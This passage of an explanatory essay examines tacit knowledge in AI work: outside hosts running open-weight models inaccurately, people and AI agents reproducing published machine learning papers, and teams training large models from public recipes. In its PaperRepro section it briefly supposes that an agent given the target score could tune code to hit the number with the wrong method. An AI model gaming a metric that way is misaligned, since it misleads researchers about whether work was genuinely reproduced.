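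Moonshot released a broader test alongside its later K2.6 model. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many strange scores had come from people using the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and outside hosts. The new test has six parts, including reading images and solving long maths problems, and takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot argues that the knowledge to run open weights correctly must be open too, and it now gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their software before release.

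### Hosts of gpt-oss and newer models

OpenAI doesn't check outside hosts of gpt-oss-120b in this way, but others have compared them. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis did so within weeks of the model's release in August 2025, running a mathematics competition 32 times on each host. Willison (2025) wrote in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the differences surprised him. The blogger Nils Durner records that Amazon's Bedrock service was 6.3 points behind the leading hosts on a science test, though its reported accuracy later improved. *Token Arena* (2026) still found that 19 services running the model differed by up to 9.5 points on the same mathematics competition and by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality.

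These comparisons are only between hosts, so they can't show whether even the best host was running the model correctly. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that compares each host with a reference copy, which the company runs itself using the official weights and the developer's recommended settings. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists three equally weighted tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. The company repeats each test three or ten times and reports a host's score as a percentage of the reference score.

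By late November 2026, 10 of the 15 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored between 97% and 104%. The others were Novita (93%), Cerebras (92%), Groq (90%), Together (81%) and Google Vertex (78%). In August, Artificial Analysis had found that some hosts got 22% of tool-calling tasks right, compared with 37% for the reference, because they handled tool calls differently. Some hosts also gave the model less room for long documents, or got much less reasoning out of it at the same setting.

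Hosts did better with some newer models. For Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis scored all ten outside hosts between 95% and 101%. In August, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored only slightly above it. This is good evidence for the artifact position, because Artificial Analysis had not trained the model but came close to DeepSeek's own results using public weights and free software, at least on these three tests. It did have help from SGLang's programmers, who had already published a build of their software for the model.

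Together AI scored 81% for gpt-oss-120b and 101% for Kimi K3, so a general lack of skill probably doesn't explain the lower score. The company may have chosen a cheaper or faster setup for the older model, or it may have missed a fault.

### Small faults add up and stay hidden

A fault that looks minor in a single answer can ruin an agent's task, which may take dozens of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It completes a 50-step task 61% of the time at 99% reliability per step, but only 8% of the time at 95%. At vLLM's 76% rate of correctly formatted calls, five calls in a row would all be correctly formatted only about a quarter of the time.

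The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice their mistakes and try again. An agent with 95% reliability per step that recovers from half of its failures completes 50 steps 28% of the time, compared with 8% without recovery. That is still less than half the rate of an agent with 99% reliability and no recovery.

Users may not notice such faults because the model still writes fluently, and tests can miss them too. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared hosts of six open-weight models. One host of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored close to normal on knowledge questions but very badly on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. On a smaller set of multi-step maths problems, the 11 hosts of that model scored between 40% and 75%. Price did not predict accuracy, although more expensive hosts were usually faster. Two hosts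 that advertised the same level of quantization could also differ sharply.

Comparing the tokens themselves is a more sensitive method. *DiFR* (2025) compared about 500,000 tokens from each of several public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B against a reference copy, and found that some hosts diverged much more than others. It warned that this was evidence of a different setup, not necessarily of a worse model. To find out whether a difference matters, a host still has to test the model on the kind of work its customers do.

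Adapting a model can also go wrong without an obvious error. To fine-tune a chat model, engineers usually train it on example conversations and mask the user's messages, so the model learns only from the replies. If they mask the wrong part, the model learns to imitate users, and its measured error still falls because it is getting better at the wrong task. Results can also suffer if engineers format the examples with one chat template and run the finished model with another. The extra start token in Ollama gives some idea of how much harm such a mismatch might do, although Pape and colleagues measured its effect on running models, not on training them. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the model's attempts while another adjusts the weights, and the probabilities they compute for each token need to match. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported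 keeping the difference to around one ten-millionth for its GLM-5.3 model. A hospital fine-tuning its first model might not know to check this.

### The makers get it wrong too

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic had trained these models itself and was running them on three kinds of processor. The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on some processors, which corrupted the output of several models. The third was in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a processor, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

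*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* explains why the compiler bug was hard to find (McAllister, 2025). To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely next tokens, and under some conditions this method could drop the best token. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the deeper bug. A team that copied all of the old code would have kept this protection without knowing it, while one that relied on the engineers' explanation at the time would have left it out.

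The routing bug affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A test of 100 requests would have had about a 45% chance of including none of them (0.992¹⁰⁰). Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company's privacy rules further slowed the search by limiting which conversations its engineers could read.

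Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026, when it traced six weeks of complaints about its programming agent, Claude Code, to three changes in the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights were unaffected. A model's makers can also run it badly, so some of the outside hosts' failures probably reflect the difficulty of the work rather than their distance from the makers.

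### How much of this was tacit

Most of these faults, such as a missing marker, an extra token or a short output limit, were easy to describe once somebody had found them. In Collins's terms, knowing about them was relational tacit knowledge, which people could have written down but hadn't. Moonshot may also have withheld some of it. The company knew that its service corrected labels and blocked unavailable tools, and nobody could have learned of either step from the weights.

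The vLLM case fits both predictions about outside hosts. The software did badly even with the right weights and improved after an engineer talked to Moonshot, as Collins would expect. But while the laser builders each had to visit or telephone someone, only one engineer had to talk to Moonshot, because that conversation led to a corrected file that everyone could download.

Finding the faults took a skill that is harder to write down. The engineer had to suspect the template and think of a way to bypass vLLM's formatting. Other people can now reuse some of that skill through black-boxing. For example, EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages Moonshot's test in a general evaluation tool. However, a test finds only the kinds of fault its designers thought to look for. Moonshot's first verifier covered only tool calls, and the company had to add other checks later.

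The good results for Kimi K3 don't show how much contact hosts need with a new model's developer, because Moonshot already had a policy of giving hosts early access. The remaining gaps for gpt-oss-120b are more informative, since two large hosts still scored about a fifth below the reference fifteen months after its release, even though Artificial Analysis had published the settings for matching it. Weak incentives seem a likelier explanation than missing tacit knowledge, because hosts have to pay for longer answers and more careful testing, and their customers may never notice the difference.

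## Repeating published results from papers and code, by people and by AI agents

Someone repeating a research result often starts with only a paper, perhaps with some code, and has to train the model again, whereas an outside host starts with a trained model. Most machine learning papers describe experiments that fit on a few processors, so people outside the original team have often tried to reproduce them, and AI agents now do too. If the skill stays with people, many of these attempts should fail until the original team answers questions.

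### One person and 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to implement the methods in 255 papers between 2012 and 2017 without looking at their authors' code, mostly for a software library he was writing. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway. For example, if a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster, 300 times was close enough. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

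Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Papers were reproduced more often if they gave their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how many examples the model processes at a time. So were papers with more tables, perhaps because a table gives the reader exact numbers to aim for. Papers with many equations per page were reproduced less often. Readability was the strongest predictor, but Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete implementation, which is almost the same as measuring ease of reproduction. The year of publication made no significant difference, although the oldest paper dated from 1984.

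Raff also wrote to authors about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Collins's laser study would lead us to expect something like this. But these figures imply that Raff reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers, or 68%, without contacting anyone. The answers that helped with the harder papers came by email, so the authors were able to put them into words.

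The replies may not have caused all of that difference. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, point out that authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help. Raff adds that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying.

Looking back, Raff blamed his failures on ambiguous notation, missing steps, derivatives he had to work out himself, and "minor" settings that made a big difference. He rarely suspected that a result was false. The authors could have written down the missing information, which makes it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms.

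Papers that needed a cluster of connected computers may be an exception. Raff had access to clusters but never reproduced such a paper. He wondered whether the papers left out necessary details about how the machines were connected and shared the work, or whether the software for using clusters was just less mature, but he did not have enough evidence to decide. Pineau and colleagues note that other groups reproduced two famously expensive systems, Google's language model BERT and the Go program AlphaGo, within months, so at least some well-equipped teams could overcome the obstacle.

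An obvious weakness of Raff's study is that he made all the attempts himself, and another researcher might have succeeded with different papers. Some of his early choices were well-known methods that he could look up in lecture notes, so he was not always working from the paper alone. A failure may also only mean that he stopped too soon, since one of his successes took four and a half years of intermittent work.

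### When the original result was partly luck

Someone outside the original team can repeat the training correctly and still miss the published score. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed fixes them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues studied how much such details affect programs that learn by trial and reward, for example to make a simulated animal run.

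*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes the most surprising test in a study of deep reinforcement learning. The researchers ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings but different seeds, and averaged the results in two groups of five. The averages differed so much that the two groups seemed to come from different algorithms. Yet none of the papers they reviewed, including their own, had used more than five seeds.

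Some simple statistics show why five is too few. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of s, the difference between the averages of two groups of n runs has a standard deviation of

s√(2/n).

With five runs in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.63s, where s is the standard deviation across runs. If the results follow a bell curve, about one in three comparisons between identical methods will show a difference larger than that. Halving the standard error requires four times as many runs, or 20 in each group.

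Henderson and colleagues found that hyperparameters and the choice of codebase, as well as seeds, made standard algorithms hard to reproduce. Pineau and colleagues cite other studies in which new methods lost their advantage once somebody tuned the old ones as carefully. In those cases the original team had misunderstood its own result, as the laser builders did when they insisted on precisely machined electrodes. Running more experiments corrected the mistake, which asking the team for help would not have done.

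### More links, but not always more code

Raff deliberately worked without the authors' code. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried to make code easier to get. Pineau and colleagues report that the conference told authors it expected them to publish code with accepted papers, though it did not require this. It also made authors fill in a checklist about their experiments and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers.

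The share of accepted papers that linked to code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers, many of them as coursework. The organisers did not calculate a success rate because they thought the findings were too detailed for a single score. Answers to the checklist showed that the advice on random seeds had not yet spread widely. In 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, but in 36% they said that error bars, which show how much results vary, did not apply to their work.

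Since then the supply of code seems to have levelled off. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined more than 55,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Their software searched each paper for a link, tried to download the code and used an AI model to check what was there. In 2025, between 41% and 51% of papers at each conference had working links to training or testing code. This does not show that sharing has fallen since 2019, because the NeurIPS organisers counted links without checking where they led. The study also found repositories still marked "code coming soon" a year or more later.

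They conclude that code sharing fell at all five conferences in 2025, but their tables show that the share of papers with either kind of code barely changed at ICLR and ICML. The share with training code did fall at all five, from 47% to 36% in a year at NeurIPS but by only about one percentage point at ICML. Testing code alone lets someone check a finished model but doesn't show how to train another.

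Some researchers say they did not release their code because they had no time to tidy it up or because the programmer has left. Some companies hold theirs back to delay competitors, and only this is withholding knowledge in the strict sense. Even published code can mislead, because it sometimes differs from what the paper describes or leaves out a step that raised the reported score. Someone with both the paper and the code may therefore still need to work out which one describes the method that produced the result.

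### An agent that reads around the paper

AI agents can now do some of this investigative work. Li and colleagues built PaperRepro, an agent that looks for the decisions a paper's text leaves open. They divide those decisions into three levels according to which resource first settles them.

| Level | What the agent has | Name for the decisions it can now settle |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | The paper, plus the papers it cites and their code | Relational |
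| R₂ | All of that, plus the results of running its own attempt | Somatic |
| R₃ | All of that, plus code and test results from the wider field | Collective |

For example, somatic tacit knowledge is the set

{ φ ∈ Φ : R₁ ⊬ φ and R₂ ⊢ φ },

where Φ contains every decision that matters for reproducing the paper. The definition depends on the agent. A cleverer one would settle more decisions from the text alone, and those decisions would stop being tacit. It also depends on the order of the levels. If everyone in a field knows a trick, but a trial run would reveal it anyway, the definition makes it somatic rather than collective.

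PaperRepro first has a language model rank the cited papers five times by how useful their code would be, and keeps the top few. It compares the target paper with each of these, component by component, and sorts the components into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write. In two of the three fields that Li and colleagues studied, more than 70% of the first draft came from older code. The agent then runs the draft, revises it using the error messages and scores, and repeats. Finally, it consults notes it made earlier while practising on other papers from the same field.

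Li and colleagues collected 191 papers for practice, 30 for choosing which notes to keep and 40 for the final test. The papers covered recommendation systems, the analysis of time series (measurements taken at regular intervals) and learning from networks of connected items. For each test paper, they compared the score P from the official code with the score P̂ from the agent's code:

gap = |P − P̂| / max(P, P̂) × 100%.

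If the official code scores 0.80 and the agent's code scores 0.72, the gap is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. The gap is still 10% if the scores are swapped, because it measures how closely the agent's score matches the official one, not whether it is higher. Code that doesn't run scores zero, which makes the gap 100%.

The average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the best rival agent. The system's gap ranged from 3% for long-term forecasting to 25% for anomaly detection. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time in two of the fields.

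| Version of the agent | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| No component-by-component comparison with cited papers | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| No notes from practice on other papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| No selection of the most useful cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| No feedback from running the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Feedback mattered most, and without it the gap rose from about 10% to about 50%. Much of the benefit may have come from ordinary debugging rather than a subtle feel for training. If 44% of the programs had crashed, with each crash counted as a 100% gap, and the rest had been as accurate as the complete agent's, the average gap would also have been about 50% (0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 10%).

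The agent also had the target score and could keep changing the code until it came close, so it could in principle reach the right number with the wrong method. Raff had published scores to aim for too, so this doesn't make the comparison with human attempts unfair. Experts who read the agent's code gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10 for faithfulness and completeness, compared with 6.2 for the best rival.

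The agent's language model, Claude Opus 4.5, may also have seen some of the answers during training. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by using test papers from 2025 or later, but many of those came out in January 2025, ten months before Anthropic released the model. Prior exposure cannot explain why PaperRepro scored higher than the other systems, since they all ran on the same model, but it could have raised all their scores above what they would be on new work.

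### Whether the agent recovered anything tacit

Most of what PaperRepro found was merely unstated, and a patient reader could have found much of it in the cited code. For other decisions, trial runs showed which choice worked, and the agent could then write that choice into a file.

The notes from practice are more interesting because Collins thinks that people learn collective tacit knowledge only by living in a community, and the agent had never interacted with a recommendation systems researcher. It noted simple engineering rules on its first pass through the practice papers, such as keeping data on the same processor as the model. Later it noted training tricks, and then broader advice about simplifying a model's design. The notes helped the agent and also other language models that had not done the practice.

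That last result suggests that these lessons were not collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, because once they were written down, another model could use them as soon as it read them. Researchers could presumably have made a similar list, but nobody had a reason to. This is relational tacit knowledge scattered across many people. The lessons may still go out of date, and somebody would then have to notice and collect them again.

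The test also left out many of the judgements a research community makes. People had already chosen the papers, datasets and measures of success, and had picked fields where an attempt could finish within two hours, so a mistake wasted little time.

### Code that runs and is still wrong

Trial runs help less when nothing visibly fails. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write missing functions for 25 real software projects, many of them tools for building AI systems. An agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 passed all the tests on 19.1% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it all the existing code that the correct answer relied on, its success rate rose to only about 23%.

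For example, one task involved a search system that converts documents and users' questions into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match. The system put each question into a standard template before converting it. The documents had to go into the same template for the numbers to be comparable, but nobody had written this rule down. The agent converted the documents without the template. Its code ran without an error message but failed every test, and the agent never looked for a rule it might have missed.

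PRAXIS tries to teach an agent such rules by practice. It deletes some of a project's other functions, has the agent rewrite them, and compares the results with those of the originals. When they differ, the agent works out why and writes a note. The system then shows the note automatically whenever the agent opens related code. With these notes, the agent passed 32.1% of the tasks. The newer model GPT-5.5 gained more, improving from 16.0% to 42.8%.

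Jiang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that developers absorb the missing knowledge through practice and that an agent cannot get it from reading the source code. In one variant, the agent made its notes by reading the code instead of practising, and it still passed 27.5% of the tasks. Reading therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The benchmark seems to have had 131 tasks, so practice accounts for only about six more successes.

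The bigger obstacle may have been that the agent did not know what to ask. Collins saw the same difficulty between the Moscow and Glasgow physicists, and called it mismatched salience. PRAXIS partly overcomes this without a visit, by showing the agent a note at the right moment. But PRAXIS needs working originals for comparison, and a recipient who has only a paper lacks them.

### Scores on a broader test

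PaperBench, a test that Starace, Jaffe and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of machine learning research. Agents must reproduce recent conference papers from scratch, and they get partial credit for each piece of the work. The best agent in the original study scored 21%. Hicsonmez and colleagues report a score of roughly 45% for a later system, Paper2Code, and Li and colleagues report that another, DeepCode, has surpassed human experts on key measures.

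Those later scores come from a version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it, which probably overstates what the systems could do. Code can look right to a grader and still not produce the published result. When Li and colleagues ran code from the same two systems on their own set of 40 papers, the average gaps were about 58% for Paper2Code and 53% for DeepCode. All of these systems used models that are now outdated, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today.

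Reproducing an experiment is easier than deciding which one to run. Researchers often call the skill of choosing experiments "taste", and students are supposed to learn it from their supervisors, so it is a good candidate for tacit knowledge. PaperBench does not test it, because the experiments in each paper have already been chosen.

### Whether a language model can hold tacit knowledge

Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether any of this counts as tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two sides. Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, although Davies himself had denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. By his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its internal structure carries the rule's meaning and systematically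 causes the behaviour that the rule describes, even though the system cannot state the rule. A model might qualify if it used one internal mechanism to form the past tense of thousands of verbs, rather than storing each verb separately.

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by relying on collective tacit knowledge, which forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts. Language models cannot currently take part in those conversations. Collins and Thorne also think that much of the models' apparent progress comes from people writing down and formalising what they used to say to each other, so the intelligence still belongs to the people.

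Budding's claim about what is inside a model and Collins and Thorne's claim about what it is missing could both be true, because they concern different kinds of tacit knowledge. Davies's definition depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so someone who belonged to no group could still have tacit knowledge. For Collins, the important kind comes from belonging to a group. The reproduction studies provide little evidence about Budding's claim, because they measure what agents achieve and not how the models work inside.

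PaperRepro supports Collins and Thorne's point about writing, since it got its knowledge of the field from code that people had published. But it also shows how much a machine can recover from published code without joining any conversation. It had to infer its notes from many separate programs because nobody had written them for it.

None of these studies tests the judgement that Collins and Thorne have in mind, because people chose the papers and tasks before the agents started. A direct test would be to have a model predict which new papers specialists will trust, then check whether transcripts of the specialists' discussions improve its predictions. If they did, the transcripts would have contained the knowledge. If experts who attended the discussions still did much better than a model with complete transcripts, Collins and Thorne would have good evidence that taking part matters.

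This argument may not matter to someone who only wants a working program, but it matters more to a laboratory that wants to build on the program, because an agent can recover a missing step without any person learning it. Chuma and colleagues use the term "rootless explicit knowledge" for results that people can check but that nobody understands from experience. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who has complained that people who obtain proofs by prompting an AI often cannot answer questions about them. They also cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without. Similarly, a team could use an agent to reproduce a rival's method and have nobody who knows which parts can safely be changed. The team would then depend on the agent to improve the method too.

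## Training a large model from public recipes

Most of the experiments that volunteers and AI agents have reproduced finish within hours. Training a large language model from scratch takes weeks on hundreds or thousands of processors, and few teams can afford to do it twice. Collins's argument should be strongest for training at this scale, because people get few chances to learn the job by practising it.

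### Why size changes the problem

The longer training runs take, the fewer an engineer will ever see. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained a family of open models called Salamandra. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives training times of 36 days for the version with 2 billion parameters, 49 days for 7 billion and an estimated 215 days for 40 billion. A team could finish only one 40-billion-parameter run in a year, so its engineers would be in much the same position as the weapons designers who saw a few nuclear tests in ten years.

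When a fault forces engineers to start a run again, they also lose more time and money the longer the run is and the later they notice the fault. If they notice it a tenth of the way through, they lose less than four days of a 36-day run, but about three weeks of a 215-day run.

Hardware failures are another problem, because the machines in a run work in step and one failure can stop the whole job. If each machine fails once every T days on average, a run on N machines stops about every T/N days. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk about training models at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Foreman (2026) puts T at about a year, which would mean about 44 failures a day on 16,000 machines. Meta's largest Llama 3 run used about 16,000 processors, with several in each machine, and had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

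Some failures are hard to see. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes processors with corrupted memory that sometimes returned invalid numbers without giving an error code. The Falcon engineers also stopped relying on web-based monitoring tools because these plotted only a sample of the measurements, which could hide a sudden jump in the model's error.

Results from small tests do not always carry over to a full run. Foreman compared four optimizers, the rules that turn a model's measured error into changes to its weights. In a test of 1,000 steps on a model with 2 billion parameters, the optimizer Muon ended with the lowest error and SophiaG with the highest. In much longer runs of a model that size, with 128 times as many examples per step, SophiaG reached the lowest error. Muon diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens, meaning its error shot up and training failed.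 Muon can work at scale, since Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant called MuonClip, but the short test did not show that Muon needed changing.

### Engineers on call

The best early record of a large training run comes from Meta. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's researchers built a counterpart to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model whose weights OpenAI had not released. They largely copied the settings in OpenAI's paper, partly to reduce the risk of instability.

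The run was unstable anyway. Over two months on 992 processors, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. The model's error also diverged several times. The engineers found they could recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. They had to choose a checkpoint where certain internal measurements still seemed healthy. Some of their other ideas didn't work. For example, they switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

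The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten language tasks and did worse on three. A published description was enough for a rich company to build something comparable, though its engineers had to work out for themselves how to keep the training run going. The Soviet and British bomb projects likewise succeeded after much more work than the description suggested.

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company published its full logbook so that other researchers could build on the work more easily. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, gives the logbook's length as 114 pages and estimates that the training run was active only 52% to 59% of the time. The Salamandra report notes that teams rarely release complete logbooks.

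A single logbook can also mislead readers about what is normal. Hundreds of volunteers and researchers in the BigScience project trained BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size, in 2022. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two processor failures a week and a single loss spike (a sudden jump in the error), from which the model quickly recovered. Its engineers had to intervene less than Meta's. Yet Foreman's slides, four years later, list BLOOM as a run with "frequent loss spikes", which would give a newcomer who relied on them the wrong idea of how a healthy run behaves.

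Software now does much of the work of on-call engineers. According to Foreman's table, automatic recovery handled 99% of the Llama 3 failures. At Argonne, one run stopped without an error message one evening in May 2026. After 30 minutes without output, a monitoring program ended the job, replaced a machine suspected of being at fault and restarted the run, with nobody present. This is black-boxing, as with the PCR machine, because a new team can install the program without having spent two months restarting a run by hand.

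### The run that started twice

Automatic recovery does not help when every machine is working but the model is learning badly. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes such a case in unusual detail. The company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 processors for about a month. Its engineers had already trained several models and had run more than 100 tests while developing SmolLM3.

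Within hours of the launch, training speed dropped sharply. Three things had changed since the tests: the engineers were using the full 24-terabyte dataset, they had set many more training steps, and the hardware was under sustained load. They suspected the hardware first. The drops coincided with slow disk reads, and they found that the shared storage was running out of room and moving parts of the dataset elsewhere during training. They copied the data to each machine's own disks, but the drops continued.

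The engineers then reproduced the problem on a single machine, whichever one they chose, which ruled out the hardware. The remaining possible cause was the number of steps, and when they reduced it from about 3 million to 32,000, the drops became smaller. The fault was in the data loader, the program that feeds text to the processors. It built an index that grew with the number of steps, so the short tests had barely exposed the problem. The engineers replaced the loader with the one they had used for their previous model, SmolLM2.

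After the replacement, the graph of the model's error became noisier. This reminded the engineers of a bug from a few years earlier, in which their software had shuffled documents but not the passages within a batch. They checked the loader and found that it read each document's passages in order, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. They fixed this by shuffling the data in advance, which took about an hour. A team without that memory might have accepted the noise as normal. The episode resembles the idea of an engineer who glances at a graph and knows what is wrong, although these engineers could explain what they had recognised and have now written it down.

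Training then went smoothly for two days, with the error falling and test scores rising. But at around 1 trillion tokens, the engineers compared the model with saved checkpoints of SmolLM2, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters and a similar recipe. The new model was doing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point.

The engineers had tested each change to the model's design and data, so they turned to the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits the weights of each layer between processors. SmolLM2 fit on one processor, whereas SmolLM3 needed two. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the SmolLM3 setup, once with the split and once without. The split version had a consistently higher error and lower test scores.

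The fault was that the software had given both processors the same random seed, so their starting weights were correlated when they should have been independent. The model could still learn, but less efficiently. The engineers fixed the bug with a few lines of code that added each processor's position in the group to its seed. They repeated the comparison, trained more models as a check, and restarted SmolLM3's training from the beginning.

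The engineers had missed the bug earlier because their tests of the 3-billion-parameter model also used tensor parallelism, and the results had looked reasonable. Comparing two versions of a model cannot reveal a fault that both share, so they needed a comparison from outside the current project, which the old checkpoints provided.

Hugging Face published the computing cost of the whole project:

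| Work | Processor-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 276,480 | 63% |
| Tests before the main run | 69,120 | 16% |
| Tests for later stages of training | 46,080 | 11% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 11% |
| Total | 437,760 | 100% (shares rounded) |

The engineers fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap. They expected that letting the run finish would have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 for almost twice the training compute.

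The table also gives a rough limit on how much computing a perfect recipe could save. A second team that knew everything the first had learned could skip the tests and debugging, which would save 37% of the computing, but it would still have to do the main run. This figure leaves out salaries and the earlier models on which Hugging Face's engineers had learned their trade, so the real value of their knowledge is higher. But for a model of this size, lack of computing may stop more people than lack of know-how.

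### Practice, and two or three people

The playbook has remarks that support both sides of the dispute. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and predicts that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year. But it also estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3.

These remarks are compatible if the two or three people have done it before. The small number shows how much of the work the tools now do, not whether beginners could use them. The people making the estimate have trained many models, and experts often misjudge what beginners don't know. Hugging Face, however, advises new teams to start small, train a new model every two or three months and learn from each one. It does not tell them to recruit veterans. This advice implies that the skill comes from practice,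 which a team with enough computing power can get without meeting anyone from an older laboratory.

Practice matters partly because good published advice can be wrong for a new model. The SmolLM3 engineers had read a study that recommended making code a quarter of the training text, since code seemed to help with reasoning in ordinary language too. When they tried this, their scores on English tests fell significantly, and they settled on 10%. Nobody had withheld anything, and the recommendation was easy to write down, but a reader could not tell from it whether it applied to a different model with different data.

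Lewis Tunstall, who leads Hugging Face's work on post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), goes further. He says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, the abstract of a lecture, that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". The playbook gives an example from post-training. The software that prepared SmolLM3's training conversations had deleted every system message, the text that tells an assistant how to behave. The bug had not shown up in the engineers' test scores, and they found it by chatting with unfinished versions of the model. A paper would rarely mention a bug that its authors had fixed, so its readers would not learn to look for one.

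Copying an existing design can make up for some missing tacit knowledge. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the design of DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen team based its first models on Meta's Llama. Both teams benefited from years of other people's corrections, as the laser builders did when they copied a design with a short wire.

### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, and a report on how it trained the model, but not the training code or data. This gave outsiders an unusually good chance to try training a model from a public recipe. Many groups attempted to repeat the work, mostly starting from existing pretrained models, which made the attempts affordable.

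R1's reinforcement learning uses a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for that question. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

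Hugging Face began its own attempt about a week after the release. Its project page, *Open R1* (2025), divides the work into three steps: train small models on R1's answers, reproduce the reinforcement learning, and reproduce the whole sequence of training stages.

The engineers made quick progress on the first step because they had R1 itself, though they still needed some trial and error. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from the first week, reports that 16 processors had enough memory for only 8 answers at a time, while 32 could handle 32. By 26 May 2025 they had a public set of 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and had used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 51.3 for the small model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way. It was slightly ahead on science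 and programming but behind on a second mathematics test, by 89.0 to 93.5.

This is strong evidence that a model's weights can pass on a capability without the makers' help. Repeating the reinforcement learning without R1's answers requires more of the makers' knowledge, and in May 2026 the project page still did not list the second or third step as complete. Other groups had published working systems by then, so Hugging Face had less reason to finish its own, and the missing steps do not prove that its engineers couldn't do it.

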